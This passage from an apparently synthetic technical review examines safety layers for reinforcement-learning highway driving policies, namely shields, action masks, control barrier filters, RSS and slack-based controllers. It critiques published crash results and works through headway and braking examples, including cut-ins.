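The policy trained with the shield settled after almost 2,000 drives and lost only about 0.025 points per decision (a perfect drive loses none). Training without the shield produced no decent policy and always ended in collision. The shielded policy also drove faster on average than a rule-based controller with lane changes, except in dense traffic, where changing lanes was neither safe nor useful.

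The experiment suggests that a shield speeds up learning when data are limited, but it does not prove that penalties cannot work. Training without the shield failed, but the 10,000 drives add up to at most 23 days of driving, whereas one of the self-play policies described earlier learned from 630 years. Even late in training, a 200-step drive would contain about 40 random actions, any of which could cause a crash.

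Nageshrao and colleagues then tested whether the policy could learn from the shield's interventions after the initial training. Over 30,000 further drives, the number of interventions fell when they kept retraining the policy and levelled off when they did not, but it never reached zero. The researchers suggest this is because the network still makes occasional errors or because the safety rules are too rigid.

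The training method may also contribute. It lowers the value of a rejected action, but the situation keeps most of its value as long as a good alternative remains. Training therefore does little to keep the policy well away from the point where the check fails, and near that point a small error can trigger the shield.

### Cancelling dangerous lane changes

A check that depends on predictions can fail when other drivers do something unexpected. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Lane Change Decision-making through Deep Reinforcement Learning with Rule-based Constraints*, trained a DQN to stay in its lane or move left or right, while a rule-based controller set the speed. Their shield predicted the paths of nearby cars, assuming that each would hold its speed and lane. It cancelled a lane change if the ego car would come too close to any of them.

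They tested each policy on ten laps of a simulated highway, each about 7 km long.

| Policy | Laps without a collision | Lane changes per lap |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices with the check | 6 of 10 | 152.6 |
| Fixed rules | 6 of 10 | 8.4 |
| DQN | 2 of 10 | 37.4 |
| DQN with the check | 8 of 10 | 8.8 |

Even random lane changes with the check were safer than the DQN's choices without it. But the check did not prevent every crash, although Wang and colleagues say its purpose is to ensure "absolute security". Staying in the lane can be unsafe, and neighbouring cars sometimes change speed or lane.

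With only ten laps per policy, the difference between eight and six safe laps could easily be due to chance. The comparison is also unclear, because Wang and colleagues state that all four policies used the same "low-level corrector". If that includes the check, the plain DQN had it too, and the difference must come from training.

In *Lane Change Decision-Making through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ghimire, Roy Choudhury and Lagudu (2021) repeated the experiment with the published code and reported the same safety rates. Their table also repeats the original figure of 8.80 lane changes, while their text gives an average of 10, so the replication adds little independent evidence. They also noticed that minor collisions by the ego car sometimes set off a series of collisions behind it, which would be missed by counting only whether the ego car crashed.

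### Gap tests at lane entry and exit

A truck takes several seconds to change lanes, and for most of that time it blocks both. Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, account for this with an action mask that estimates future gaps. For lane width $w_{\text{lane}}$, truck width $w_{\text{ego}}$ and lateral speed $v_{\text{lat}}$, the truck enters the new lane and leaves the old one at

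$$t_{\text{enter}} = \frac{w_{\text{lane}} - w_{\text{ego}}}{2v_{\text{lat}}}, \qquad t_{\text{exit}} = \frac{w_{\text{lane}} + w_{\text{ego}}}{2v_{\text{lat}}}$$

With a 3.5 m lane, a 2.5 m wide truck and a lateral speed of 0.7 m/s, the truck starts to cross the line after 0.7 s and clears its old lane after 4.3 s. The whole lane change takes 5 s. In the study, the lanes were 3.2 m wide and the lateral speed was 0.8 m/s, so a lane change took 4 s.

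The required gap comes from the IDM, the car-following formula that controlled the other traffic in some of the self-play tests:

$$s_{\min} = s_0 + v\,T + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{a\,b}}$$

Here $v$ is the speed of the vehicle behind, $\Delta v$ is how fast it is closing in, $s_0$ is the standstill gap, $T$ is the minimum headway, $a$ is the maximum acceleration and $b$ is the comfortable braking rate.

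The next table shows the tests applied to a truck at 22 m/s, with illustrative values of 2 m, 1 s, 1 m/s² and 2 m/s² for these four parameters. The mask allows the lane change only if every gap is large enough.

| Other vehicle | Time of the test | Gap required then | Gap required now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader in the current lane, 20 m/s | 4.3 s (exit) | 40 m | 48 m |
| Vehicle ahead in the target lane, 21 m/s | 0.7 s (entry) | 32 m | 32 m |
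| The same vehicle | 5 s (end) | 32 m | 37 m |
| Vehicle behind in the target lane, 25 m/s | 0.7 s (entry) | 54 m | 56 m |

A mask that checked only the present gap would let the truck start a lane change 40 m behind its current leader. By the time the truck had left the lane, the gap would have shrunk to 31 m.

Two details of the published formulas weaken the mask unless the software handles them differently. First, the distances run from front bumper to front bumper, while the IDM formula uses the gap between vehicles. The measured distance to the vehicle behind therefore includes the truck's whole length. If the truck is 16 m long, a measured 56 m leaves a gap of only 40 m.

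Second, the required gap becomes very small when the vehicle ahead is faster. If the vehicle ahead in the target lane drives at 25 m/s, the last term is −23 m, so the required gap is less than 1 m. The mask would then allow the truck to pull in directly behind it, with a headway close to zero. Setting the last term to zero whenever it is negative would prevent this.

The mask covers only lane changes. To control following distance, the policy selects a desired headway of 1, 2 or 3 s, and an IDM controller updates the truck's acceleration every 0.1 s. The desired headway therefore cannot be less than 1 s, although the actual headway can fall below that when the vehicle ahead brakes or another vehicle cuts in.

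Pathare and colleagues trained one policy that lets a user change the priorities given to safety, energy cost and travel time without retraining. The mask stays the same, so even a user who gives safety almost no weight cannot make the truck perform a forbidden lane change.

Training the policy without the mask produced fewer collision-free combinations of energy cost and travel time, and the more reliable ones cost more. However, each setting had only five test drives of about 3 km, so a setting with no crashes could still have a crash rate as high as 45% per drive, at 95% confidence.

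### A table of allowed actions

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, use safe distance to restrict both speed and lane changes. Their system, MoE-RM-SRL, checks the gaps ahead and behind in the current and target lanes. In most cases, the gap ahead passes if it exceeds the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety distance, calculated assuming no acceleration during the reaction time.

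The usual formula can give too short a distance when the ego vehicle can brake harder than its leader, so a separate formula covers this case. In the earlier example, the usual formula gives zero but the ego vehicle needs 4 m. The separate formula, as published, also gives zero, apparently because of a sign error. Adding its last term instead of subtracting it gives the correct 4 m.

The four tests have 16 possible combinations of results, and a 16-row table lists the allowed actions for each. The rows reduce to four cases:

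| Gap ahead | Gap behind | Allowed speed choices | If both target-lane gaps are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Faster, keep speed, slower | Lane change also allowed |
| Safe | Too short | Faster, keep speed | Lane change also allowed |
| Too short | Safe | Slower | Lane change also allowed |
| Too short | Too short | Keep speed | Only a lane change allowed |

In the last case, neither gap is safe and no safe lane change is available, yet the table allows the ego vehicle only to keep its speed.

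The system contains eleven DQNs, which Yan and colleagues call experts. One covers all four actions (faster, keep speed, slower and change lanes), four cover three actions each, and six cover two each. The four-action network picks first. If the table forbids its choice, the network trained without that action picks from the other three. If that choice is also forbidden, the network for the remaining two actions picks, and if the table forbids that choice too, the system takes the last action. Yan and colleagues chose this design to avoid the sudden changes in behaviour that can occur when a rule-based controller takes over from a learned policy.

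Each network learns only from actions that it selected and the car carried out. However, its training targets use its own short list of actions for later steps as well. A network without "faster" therefore estimates future reward as if the car could never accelerate again, even though the full list may be available one step later.

The car earns the reward only when the relevant gaps are safe, as with the withheld rewards described earlier. A "reward machine", a small set of states with transition rules, tracks whether the car is keeping or changing lanes and whether the gaps are safe.

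### Results of the combined system

Yan and colleagues tested the system in CARLA, and the table gives the share of test drives without a collision. The plain DQN had only rewards and penalties. The shield tried actions in order of Q-value, as in the work of Mirchevska and colleagues. In the scenarios with forced cut-ins, nearby cars sometimes changed lanes when the ego car came close.

| Scenario | Plain DQN | Shield | Shield with mapping | MoE-RM-SRL |
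|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 8.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Merging | 97.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Exiting | 62.1% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Two lanes, forced cut-ins | 5.0% | 38.0% | 87.5% | 92.9% |
| Merging, forced cut-ins | 62.0% | 89.7% | 88.5% | 95.4% |
| Exiting, forced cut-ins | 27.5% | 66.6% | 85.8% | 92.7% |

"Mapping" adapts the two-lane rules to other road layouts. It also treats a vehicle near the line between two lanes as being in both, which probably explains its large effect when other cars cut in. A Lagrangian version of the DQN avoided collisions in 96.9% of ordinary two-lane drives, but in only 37.9% of drives with forced cut-ins.

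On a three-lane road, MoE-RM-SRL had no collisions in normal traffic but crashed in 13.4% of drives with forced cut-ins. Yan and colleagues still conclude that it stays collision-free in both training and use. In the two-lane scenario with forced cut-ins, they report no collisions during training but crashes in 7.1% of test drives, and they do not explain the difference.

The plain DQN crashed in nearly every training drive in the merging scenario, but in only 2.7% of test drives. Frequent crashes in training do not necessarily mean the finished policy will crash, which is another reason for caution about the Ford result.

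Yan and colleagues also removed one component at a time in the two-lane scenario with forced cut-ins:

| Version | Drives without a collision |
|---|---|
| Full system | 92.9% |
| Without the reward machine | 87.1% |
| Without the eleven-network selection | 38.8% |
| Without mapping | 37.7% |

Removing the eleven networks probably also removes the table of allowed actions, which may be why the networks look essential here. The shield with mapping reaches 87.5% with only one network, about the same as the eleven networks without the reward machine. Most of the safety gain therefore seems to come from blocking actions and from the mapping, and little from using eleven networks.

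These results provide little evidence about headway. Yan and colleagues report collisions rather than gaps, and they use the same symbol for reaction time and the 0.125 s simulation step. If the two are equal, a car at 10 m/s passes the test with a gap of 1.25 m, a headway of 0.125 s, behind a leader with the same speed and braking. The ego car's top speed was also only 10 m/s (36 km/h), far below normal highway speed.

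The system also read the true position and speed of every vehicle from the simulator, whereas a real car has to estimate them from its sensors. If it overestimates the gap to the vehicle ahead by 5 m, a distance test with no margin can pass when the true gap is 5 m too short.

### What the policy learns from corrected mistakes

A shield can prevent a dangerous action without teaching the policy to avoid it. Suppose the policy chooses "faster" at a short gap and the shield brakes instead. What the policy learns depends on what the training program stores:

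- **Braking and its outcome.** The policy learns about braking but nothing new about "faster". Its estimate for "faster" comes from other situations, including longer gaps where accelerating went well.
- **"Faster" with the outcome of braking.** The policy learns that "faster" is harmless at short gaps, because the shield always turns it into braking. It may come to depend on the shield.
- **"Faster" with a penalty.** The policy learns to avoid the action, as long as the penalty outweighs the expected gain.

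The Ford system stores braking in the safe buffer and stores "faster", with the collision reward, in the collision buffer. Storing both actions gives its policy the best chance of learning the shield's rules. MoE-RM-SRL stores only the executed action, in the buffer of the network that selected it. If the table rejects the first network's choice, that network receives no feedback and may make the same choice again.

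A mask also prevents the policy from taking forbidden actions, so training provides no direct evidence about their consequences. Constrained Q-learning, which Yan and colleagues mention, builds the safety constraints into the value updates, so a forbidden action does not raise the estimated value of a situation.

Removing the safety layer after training could therefore expose mistakes that never mattered before. A policy that had never been allowed to accelerate at a 10 m gap might do so and reach a 5 m gap, which it had never seen in training. Its value estimates there could be badly wrong, so it could make further mistakes.

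How serious this would be for driving policies is largely untested. Nageshrao et al., Pathare et al. and Yan et al. compared training with and without a safety layer, but none reports removing the layer from a finished policy. The Ford intervention count provides an indirect measure, because each intervention marks an action that the policy would otherwise have taken. At one decision per second, even one intervention per 1,000 decisions means one about every 17 minutes. A mask produces no such count, but a designer can obtain one by recording how often the mask removed the policy's preferred action.

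## Correcting acceleration with barrier functions and formal distance rules

Masks and shields accept or reject whole actions. If the policy can only hold its speed or brake at 2 m/s², a mask that rules out holding speed forces it to brake at 2 m/s², even when 0.4 m/s² would be enough. A safety filter instead changes the acceleration command as little as possible. It can also run many times between two policy decisions.

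*Safety-Critical Traffic Control by Connected Automated Vehicles* (2023) describes such a filter for vehicles that smooth traffic flow. The filter solves a quadratic program, an optimisation with a squared objective and linear constraints. For a single limit on acceleration, the program is

$$\min_a\; (a - a_{\text{policy}})^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad a \le a_{\text{limit}}$$

The solution is the smaller of the two values. The filter needs a solver when it also has to handle steering or several vehicles at once.

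### The headway barrier

The limit comes from a control barrier function, which is non-negative in safe states and restricts the control so that it stays non-negative. For a minimum headway $\tau$, gap $d$, ego speed $v$ and leader speed $v_L$, the function is the distance to spare:

$$h = d - \tau v$$

The gap changes at the rate $v_L - v$, and the required distance $\tau v$ changes at the rate $\tau a$, so

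$$\dot h = v_L - v - \tau a$$

The filter lets $h$ shrink only in proportion to what is left of it, $\dot h \ge -\alpha h$, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Under this condition $h$ never falls below $h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, so it can approach zero but not cross it. Solving for the acceleration gives

$$a \le \frac{v_L - v + \alpha h}{\tau}$$

Suppose the minimum headway is 1.3 s, the gap is 42 m, the ego vehicle drives at 30 m/s, the leader drives at 28 m/s, and $\alpha$ is 0.5 per second. The required distance is 39 m, so $h$ is 3 m and the acceleration limit is (−2 + 1.5)/1.3, or about −0.38 m/s². If the policy commands zero acceleration, the filter makes the car brake gently. If the policy keeps commanding positive acceleration, the braking peaks at about 0.5 m/s², and the car settles at 28 m/s with a gap of 36.4 m, which is 1.3 s behind the leader.

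The constant $\alpha$ determines how early the filter acts. In the same situation, a value of 0.1 gives a limit of −1.3 m/s², while a value of 2 allows acceleration of up to 3.1 m/s² and delays braking. A large value is risky if the filter updates too infrequently. With $\alpha = 2$, the filter allows the policy to accelerate at 2 m/s². If the car holds that command for a full second, it reaches 32 m/s with a gap of 39 m, which is 2.6 m too short. The proof assumes that the filter updates continuously, so a real filter must run often or use a condition written for discrete steps.

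The headway barrier comes from adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows down behind other vehicles. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada, 2014) used a minimum headway of 1.8 s. This is the "half the speedometer" rule, which requires the distance in metres to be at least half the speed in km/h. Some earlier barrier methods did not let the margin shrink, so a car 150 m behind its leader could never have used up the spare distance. The 2014 paper relaxed this condition with a function that grows to infinity at the boundary. A longer paper, *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016), also analysed the form used above, which gave smoother commands in its simulations.

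Their quadratic program for cruise control gives the speed goal a slack variable, an extra quantity that lets the program miss the target speed for a penalty, but gives the headway condition none. When the two conflict, the car gives up its target speed and keeps its distance, whatever the weights.

### Braking harder than the car can

The headway barrier does not account for braking limits. Suppose a car travels at 30 m/s, 39 m behind a leader at 20 m/s, so that $h$ is zero and the closing speed is 10 m/s. The rule requires an acceleration of −10/1.3, or about −7.7 m/s². If the car can only brake at 4 m/s², no available command satisfies the rule. Even at full braking, its headway drops to about 1.18 s before returning to 1.3 s after 2.4 s of braking.

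The car has to start braking earlier. At a braking limit $b$, removing a closing speed of $v - v_L$ uses up $(v - v_L)^2/2b$ of the gap. Ames and colleagues subtract this distance whenever the ego vehicle is faster than the leader:

$$h_b = d - \tau v - \frac{(v - v_L)^2}{2b}$$

In the example the extra term is 12.5 m, so the filter now requires 51.5 m instead of 39 m. The same derivation as before gives a new limit:

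$$a \le \frac{\alpha h_b - (v - v_L)}{\tau + (v - v_L)/b}$$

With $h_b = 0$ and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the limit is −10/(1.3 + 2.5), or about −2.6 m/s², which the car can achieve. If $h_b$ is not negative, the limit stays above −$b$ at any closing speed.

The 2014 paper tests both versions in simulation. A car that wants to drive at 24 m/s starts 100 m behind a leader travelling at a steady 13.9 m/s. The intended limit for both acceleration and braking is 0.3 g (about 2.9 m/s²). With only the headway barrier, the car kept its distance but exceeded this limit both speeding up and braking. With the braking term and explicit limits, it stayed within 0.3 g by braking earlier, and it followed at a greater distance.

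That version assumes that the leader holds its speed. Ames and colleagues later extended the method to a leader that may brake at up to a known rate. Their simple formula keeps the headway distance at its value for the car's present speed throughout the stop, while their exact formula reduces it as the car slows. The table applies both to an ego vehicle at 30 m/s that can brake at 4 m/s², with a minimum headway of 1.3 s.

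| Leader | Headway barrier alone | Simple formula | Exact formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 20 m/s | 39 m | 51.5 m | 41.9 m |
| 20 m/s, may brake at 8 m/s² | 39 m | 126.5 m | 90.9 m |
| 30 m/s, may brake at 8 m/s² | 39 m | 95.3 m | 59.6 m |

In the last row, a car that keeps only the 39 m required by the headway barrier would hit the car ahead even if both started braking at the same instant.

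Both formulas assume the ego vehicle reacts instantly. If it follows at the exact formula's 59.6 m and responds one second late, it hits the stationary leader at about 15 m/s. The simple formula reserves enough headway distance to avoid contact with a delay of up to 1.3 s, but the car would not keep its minimum headway during the stop.

### Filters that keep a stopping plan ready

A formula like $h_b$ is hard to find when the road curves or several vehicles are involved. A predictive filter replaces it with a simulation. At every step it does the following:

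1. It simulates the policy's command for one step, while the leader brakes as hard as the designer assumes it can.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates a backup manoeuvre, such as full braking to a standstill.
3. If the backup avoids contact, the car carries out the command and the filter stores the backup plan.
4. If the backup fails, the car follows the plan stored at the previous step, or the filter searches for the closest command that passes.

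Suppose both vehicles drive at 30 m/s with a gap of 90 m, a step lasts one second, the ego vehicle brakes at up to 4 m/s², and the leader brakes at up to 8 m/s². If the ego vehicle holds its speed for one second and then brakes, it stops with 3.75 m to spare, so the command passes. If it first accelerates at 2 m/s², it needs a gap of 103 m, so the command fails. The closest acceleration that passes is about 0.46 m/s².

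These distances match the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) values calculated earlier for the same braking rates, because the decision step serves as the response time. A filter that runs ten times per second could therefore allow a shorter gap.

The stored plan gives the filter recursive feasibility, meaning that every permitted action leads to a state with another permitted action. In the worst case, that action is the next part of the plan. This property holds only if the plan lasts until the car is safe. A plan that ends after two seconds, with the car still moving at 22 m/s, does not show that the car can stop.

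*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) compares filters with and without a backup manoeuvre. To make the test hard, it uses ten policies from early in training with a time-to-collision reward. The vehicles drove through a simulated roundabout and an intersection, one of which they had not seen in training. Only the backup-based filters prevented all collisions on both maps. Filters that used barrier functions from earlier research to check a one-step condition did not. The result supports checking whether the car can still stop as well as whether the next step is safe, but it is only indirect evidence about highway following because the vehicles had to deal with crossing traffic.

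### The required response under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

RSS combines its distance formula with a rule for responding when the distance is too short. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a situation dangerous when two vehicles are closer than the safe distance both lengthways and sideways. Having a car 10 m ahead in the next lane is therefore not dangerous if the sideways distance is safe.

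If the ego vehicle becomes dangerously close to its leader in the same lane, the rule has two stages:

- **During the response time $\rho$**, the ego vehicle may do anything except accelerate harder than $a_{\text{max,accel}}$.
- **After the response time**, it must brake at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ or harder until the situation is no longer dangerous.

The leader must not brake harder than $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. If both vehicles comply, the distance formula guarantees that they do not touch. The required braking rate is the one used in the formula, so the car can always achieve it if the value is chosen correctly, and the −7.7 m/s² problem does not arise.

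The minimum response can be abrupt. Under the earlier assumptions, the safe distance at 30 m/s is 103 m. Suppose the ego vehicle follows at 105 m when its leader begins to slow at only 1 m/s². The situation becomes dangerous after about 0.6 s. If the ego vehicle holds its speed for the permitted 1 s, it must then brake at 4 m/s², although the leader is only 1.6 m/s slower. Less than 0.2 s of braking makes the distance safe again, but the leader is still slowing, so the cycle can soon repeat. A policy can avoid these bursts of braking by keeping a few metres more than the minimum distance or by easing off earlier.

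Unlike the headway barrier, RSS also allows the gap to shrink almost to zero during an emergency stop without breaking its guarantee. A designer who uses RSS and needs a minimum headway at every moment must add it as a separate requirement.

### LA-RL and the price of slack

*LA-RL* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) combines a learned policy with a predictive controller that uses barrier constraints. The policy, a small language model with 135 million parameters, reads a text description of the traffic and chooses whether to change lanes. The researchers retrained only its last layer and the parts that output actions and value estimates. The controller then plans acceleration and steering over ten steps of 0.2 s and carries out the first step.

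The barrier for the vehicle ahead is the distance minus a multiple of the ego vehicle's speed, minus a fixed safety distance. It is a headway barrier with an added standstill gap, although the paper gives no values for either setting. The constraint at step $k$ is

$$h_{k+1} \ge (1 - \gamma)\,h_k + \epsilon$$

where $\gamma$ is 0.8 and $\epsilon$ is a slack variable. With no slack, the margin may shrink by 80% every 0.2 s, so a 10 m margin may drop to 2 m in a single step. The constraint therefore has little effect until the car is close to its limit, although planning two seconds ahead lets the controller brake somewhat earlier.

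A negative $\epsilon$ loosens the constraint. If the margin is zero and $\epsilon$ is −2 m, the next state may be 2 m too close. If the controller uses the same slack at every step, the permitted shortfall settles at 2.5 m. The published problem sets no lower limit on $\epsilon$ and only penalizes its use.

This cost turns the constraint back into a headway penalty, now inside the controller. The simple filter from the beginning of the section shows the effect. Suppose it may exceed its limit by $s/\tau$ if it pays a squared penalty $w s^2$:

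$$\min_{a,\,s}\; (a - a_{\text{policy}})^2 + w s^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad a \le a_{\text{limit}} + \frac{s}{\tau}$$

The filter leaves out a fraction $1/(1 + w\tau^2)$ of any correction the limit requires. In the first example, the limit is −0.38 m/s². If the policy outputs +1 m/s² and $w$ is 1, the filter leaves out 37% of the correction, and the car accelerates at 0.13 m/s² instead of braking. If $w$ is 10, the filter leaves out 6%, and the car brakes at 0.31 m/s². If the policy keeps outputting +1 m/s² behind a steady leader, the car settles 1.5 m too close when $w$ is 1 and 0.15 m too close when $w$ is 10.

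A large weight therefore keeps ordinary violations small but does not remove them. If the penalty is proportional to the size of the slack instead of its square, a high enough weight can keep the slack at exactly zero whenever the constraints can be met without it. Shu and colleagues write the cost as a weighted norm, which in predictive control usually means a squared one.

Slack does help when the car cannot brake as hard as required. If the required braking is 7.7 m/s² and the car can only deliver 4 m/s², a controller without slack has no solution. With slack and a sufficient weight on it, the controller brakes as hard as the car allows. The alternative is a separate fallback for this case, such as a stored stopping plan.

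Shu and colleagues tested the system on a simulated three-lane highway in 100 one-minute drives at each traffic density. A drive counted as a failure if the car crashed or the controller found no solution.

| System | Low density | Medium density | High density |
|---|---|---|---|
| LA-RL | 100% | 98% | 84% |
| Policy with an attention network, rewards only | 94% | 22% | 2% |
| SO-DM, planner without slack | 32% | 3% | 0% |
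| DRB-FSM, planner without slack | 29% | 10% | 2% |

The improvement is large. Shu and colleagues attribute the last two systems' failures mainly to their lack of slack, but these systems also choose their manoeuvres differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of slack. Even the perfect result at low density is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 3% per minute of driving.

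A separate experiment lowered the penalty for using slack. In three harder settings, the success rate fell from 97.5% to 90%, from 92.5% to 87.5%, and from 80% to 77.5%, while the average speed rose slightly. The percentages suggest 40 drives per setting, so total failures would have risen from 12 to 18, which could easily be chance. Shu and colleagues conclude that the slack mechanism is crucial for safety, but the drop in success rates suggests instead that the car is safer when it uses less slack.

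The barrier proof behind the safety guarantees in the paper's title applies only while the slack is zero, and nothing ensures that it stays zero. Even without slack, the two-second plan does not have to end in a state from which the car can stop, and the paper does not specify how the controller predicts other vehicles' movements. The 16% failure rate in dense traffic is consistent with these gaps. LA-RL is better described as a controller with a strong distance penalty that usually keeps the car safe.

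### SECRM-2D and the maximum safe speed

Shi, Smirnov and colleagues (2024), in *SECRM-2D*, built the distance rule into the policy's choice of acceleration. Every 0.1 s, the system calculates the highest speed from which the car could still stop behind a leader that brakes suddenly. The gap $g$ must satisfy

$$g \ge \frac{v + v'}{2}\,r + \frac{v'^2}{2 d_E} - \frac{v_L^2}{2 d_L} + \epsilon$$

Here $v$ is the ego vehicle's current speed, $v'$ is its speed at the next step, $r$ is its reaction time, $d_E$ and $d_L$ are the maximum braking rates of the ego vehicle and the leader, and $\epsilon$ is now the gap left after both have stopped, typically 2 m. The highest $v'$ that satisfies the inequality is the maximum safe speed, and it gives an upper limit on acceleration.

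The network outputs a number between −3 and 3, which the system maps onto the range from full braking (−3) to this upper limit, the highest safe acceleration (3). If the limit is −1 m/s² and full braking is −4 m/s², for example, an output of 0 means −2.5 m/s². Every output therefore corresponds to a permitted acceleration, and no separate filter has to correct it.

If the leader brakes no harder than $d_L$, full braking at the next step always satisfies the inequality again, so the rule is recursively feasible in car-following and needs no slack. Shi and colleagues also assume that the ego vehicle brakes no harder than its leader, which avoids the case where this kind of formula gives too short a distance.

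For lane changes, the system applies the same inequality to the new leader and the new follower, using estimates of the follower's reaction time and braking. It forbids the change if either gap is too short. The check assumes that the ego vehicle and the follower hold their speeds for the next 0.1 s step, but a real lane change takes several seconds.

The bound permits very short headways. If both vehicles travel at 30 m/s and brake equally well, a reaction time of 0.1 s and a final gap of 2 m give a required gap of 5 m, or 0.17 s. The reward encourages the car to drive as close to its maximum safe speed as possible. Shi and colleagues point out that behind a slower leader, this means keeping the shortest safe headway. In their simulations, groups of these cars settled at the gaps the formula predicts. If the true reaction time were 1 s, a car following at 5 m would hit its leader in an emergency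 stop.

The table shows how often each system crashed. The baselines are IDM (the car-following formula used earlier), the Gipps model (which always drives at the maximum safe speed), and a policy trained with PPO and a safety term in its reward. The first three tests used a loop road, and the last two used a model of a freeway near Toronto.

| Test | SECRM-2D | IDM | Gipps | PPO with safety reward |
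|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Heavy traffic | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Emergency braking | 0% | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| Overtaking in dense freeway traffic | 0% | 13% | 14% | 23% |
| Emergency braking on the freeway | 0% | 6% | 12% | 24% |

The PPO policy did much worse when other cars braked hard, which fits the argument that a penalty learned in ordinary traffic gives little protection in rare emergencies. But on the loop, the two rule-based models, IDM and Gipps, also avoided every crash. The benefit of learning there was a better combination of speed and comfort. In normal traffic, Shi and colleagues' system was about 5 m/s faster than IDM with similar jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), and as fast as Gipps with about 40% less jerk.

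The freeway results are harder to interpret. Gipps uses the same maximum safe speed and similar lane-change checks, yet it crashed in 12% of the emergency-braking drives. One possible reason is that the rule-based models relied on the simulator's own method for lane changes required by the route. The cars ahead also braked at only 3 m/s² in that test. Shi and colleagues also report no crashes for SECRM-2D in a merging test, but nearly all the baseline figures match those from the overtaking test, so the comparison may contain a copying error.

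In dense overtaking traffic, raising the assumed reaction time of the ego vehicle and its followers from 0.1 s to a more cautious 1 s lowered the ego vehicle's average speed from 21.3 to 19.2 m/s. There were no crashes with either value.

### What each guarantee assumes

Shi and colleagues claim that the system avoids crashes if it has accurate estimates of the surrounding vehicles' reaction times and braking. The other guarantees have similar conditions. All the guarantees also assume that measurements are accurate and that no vehicle cuts in closer than the rule allows, two conditions the table leaves out.

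| Method | What it guarantees | Ego braking | Reaction time | Other drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headway barrier alone | Minimum headway | Unlimited | None | No assumption about the leader's braking |
| Barrier with braking term | Minimum headway | Reaches the assumed rate | None | Leader holds its speed or, in the 2016 version, brakes no harder than assumed |
| Predictive filter with stopping plan | No contact | Follows the stored plan | At most one decision step in the example | Leader brakes no harder than assumed |
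| RSS response | No contact | At least $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ | At most $\rho$, with limited acceleration until then | Leader brakes no harder than $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ |
| LA-RL | Nothing once it uses slack | Enough to keep slack at zero | Command takes effect within its 0.2 s step | Vehicles move as the controller predicts |
| SECRM-2D | No contact, with a final gap of $\epsilon$ | Reaches $d_E$, which is no higher than the leader's rate | 0.1 s in most tests | Leader brakes no harder than $d_L$; followers react and brake as estimated |

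The ego vehicle's braking is easy to overestimate because it depends on the road surface. If a filter assumes 4 m/s² but a wet road allows only 3 m/s², stopping from 30 m/s takes 150 m instead of 112.5 m. A gap just long enough on a dry road is then 37.5 m too short, and the filter doesn't detect the problem until the car fails to slow as planned.

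## When no available action keeps the distance

The guarantees in the last section assume that no vehicle cuts in too close, but in practice some do. *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (2018) translates the safety part of an international standard for adaptive cruise control into logic. The resulting rule requires headway to stay at or above the minimum "at all times" when the lead vehicle is close, so a single close cut-in breaks it.

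### A car enters 15 m ahead

Suppose the minimum headway is 1.3 s and the ego vehicle drives at 30 m/s with plenty of room. A car from the next lane moves in 15 m ahead, also at 30 m/s, and headway drops to 0.5 s at once. If the new leader holds its speed and the ego vehicle brakes at a constant rate $b$, headway is back at 1.3 s when

$$15 + \tfrac{1}{2} b t^2 = 1.3\,(30 - b t)$$

Gentle braking at 1 m/s² takes 5.7 s. By then the ego vehicle has slowed to 24.3 m/s and the gap has grown to 31.5 m. A slower leader makes the recovery longer and the closest approach tighter:

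| New leader's speed | Recovery at 1 m/s² | Smallest gap | Recovery at 2 m/s² | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | 5.7 s | 15 m | 3.8 s | 15 m |
| 28 m/s | 7.7 s | 13 m | 4.6 s | 14 m |
| 25 m/s | 11.6 s | 2.5 m | 6.2 s | 8.8 m |

If the new leader drives at 33 m/s, the ego vehicle can hold its speed and headway recovers in 8 s without any braking.

Worse cut-ins are common. *Anti-bullying Adaptive Cruise Control* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2024) cites research from Shanghai in which 20.6% of cut-ins had a time to collision below 1.5 s. The example above would not be among them, because its two cars travel at the same speed.

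### How each mechanism reacts

The table applies the mechanisms from earlier sections to the 15 m cut-in, with both cars at 30 m/s.

| Mechanism | Reaction |
|---|---|
| Linear headway penalty below 1.3 s | Subtracts 0.62 at the first step; every action stays available |
| Ford shield | None, because the ego vehicle is not closing in |
| MoE-RM-SRL table, if all four distance tests fail | Keep speed |
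| Headway barrier, $\alpha$ = 0.5 | Requires braking at 9.2 m/s² |
| Headway barrier, $\alpha$ = 0.1 | Requires braking at 1.8 m/s² |
| RSS, ego braking at 4 m/s² and leader at 8 m/s² | After a 1 s response time, brakes at 4 m/s² for about 2 s |
| SECRM-2D, 0.1 s reaction time, equal braking | None, because the required gap is only 5 m |

The headway penalty lowers the policy's reward for something another driver did. At one decision per second and 1 m/s² of braking, the penalties total about 2.7 points while the ego vehicle restores the distance. The first penalty is the same for every action, so it cannot improve the choice the policy makes at that moment. But it lowers the value of earlier situations, including the one in which the ego vehicle left a gap large enough to enter.

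That can teach the policy to leave less room. Suppose drivers cut in every 20 s when the ego vehicle follows at 1.3 s, and never when it follows at 1.15 s. The policy then loses about 0.13 points per second to cut-ins if it keeps the required headway, and 0.12 points per second if it follows too closely. It scores higher by always following too closely, even before counting the speed that the ego vehicle loses in each recovery.

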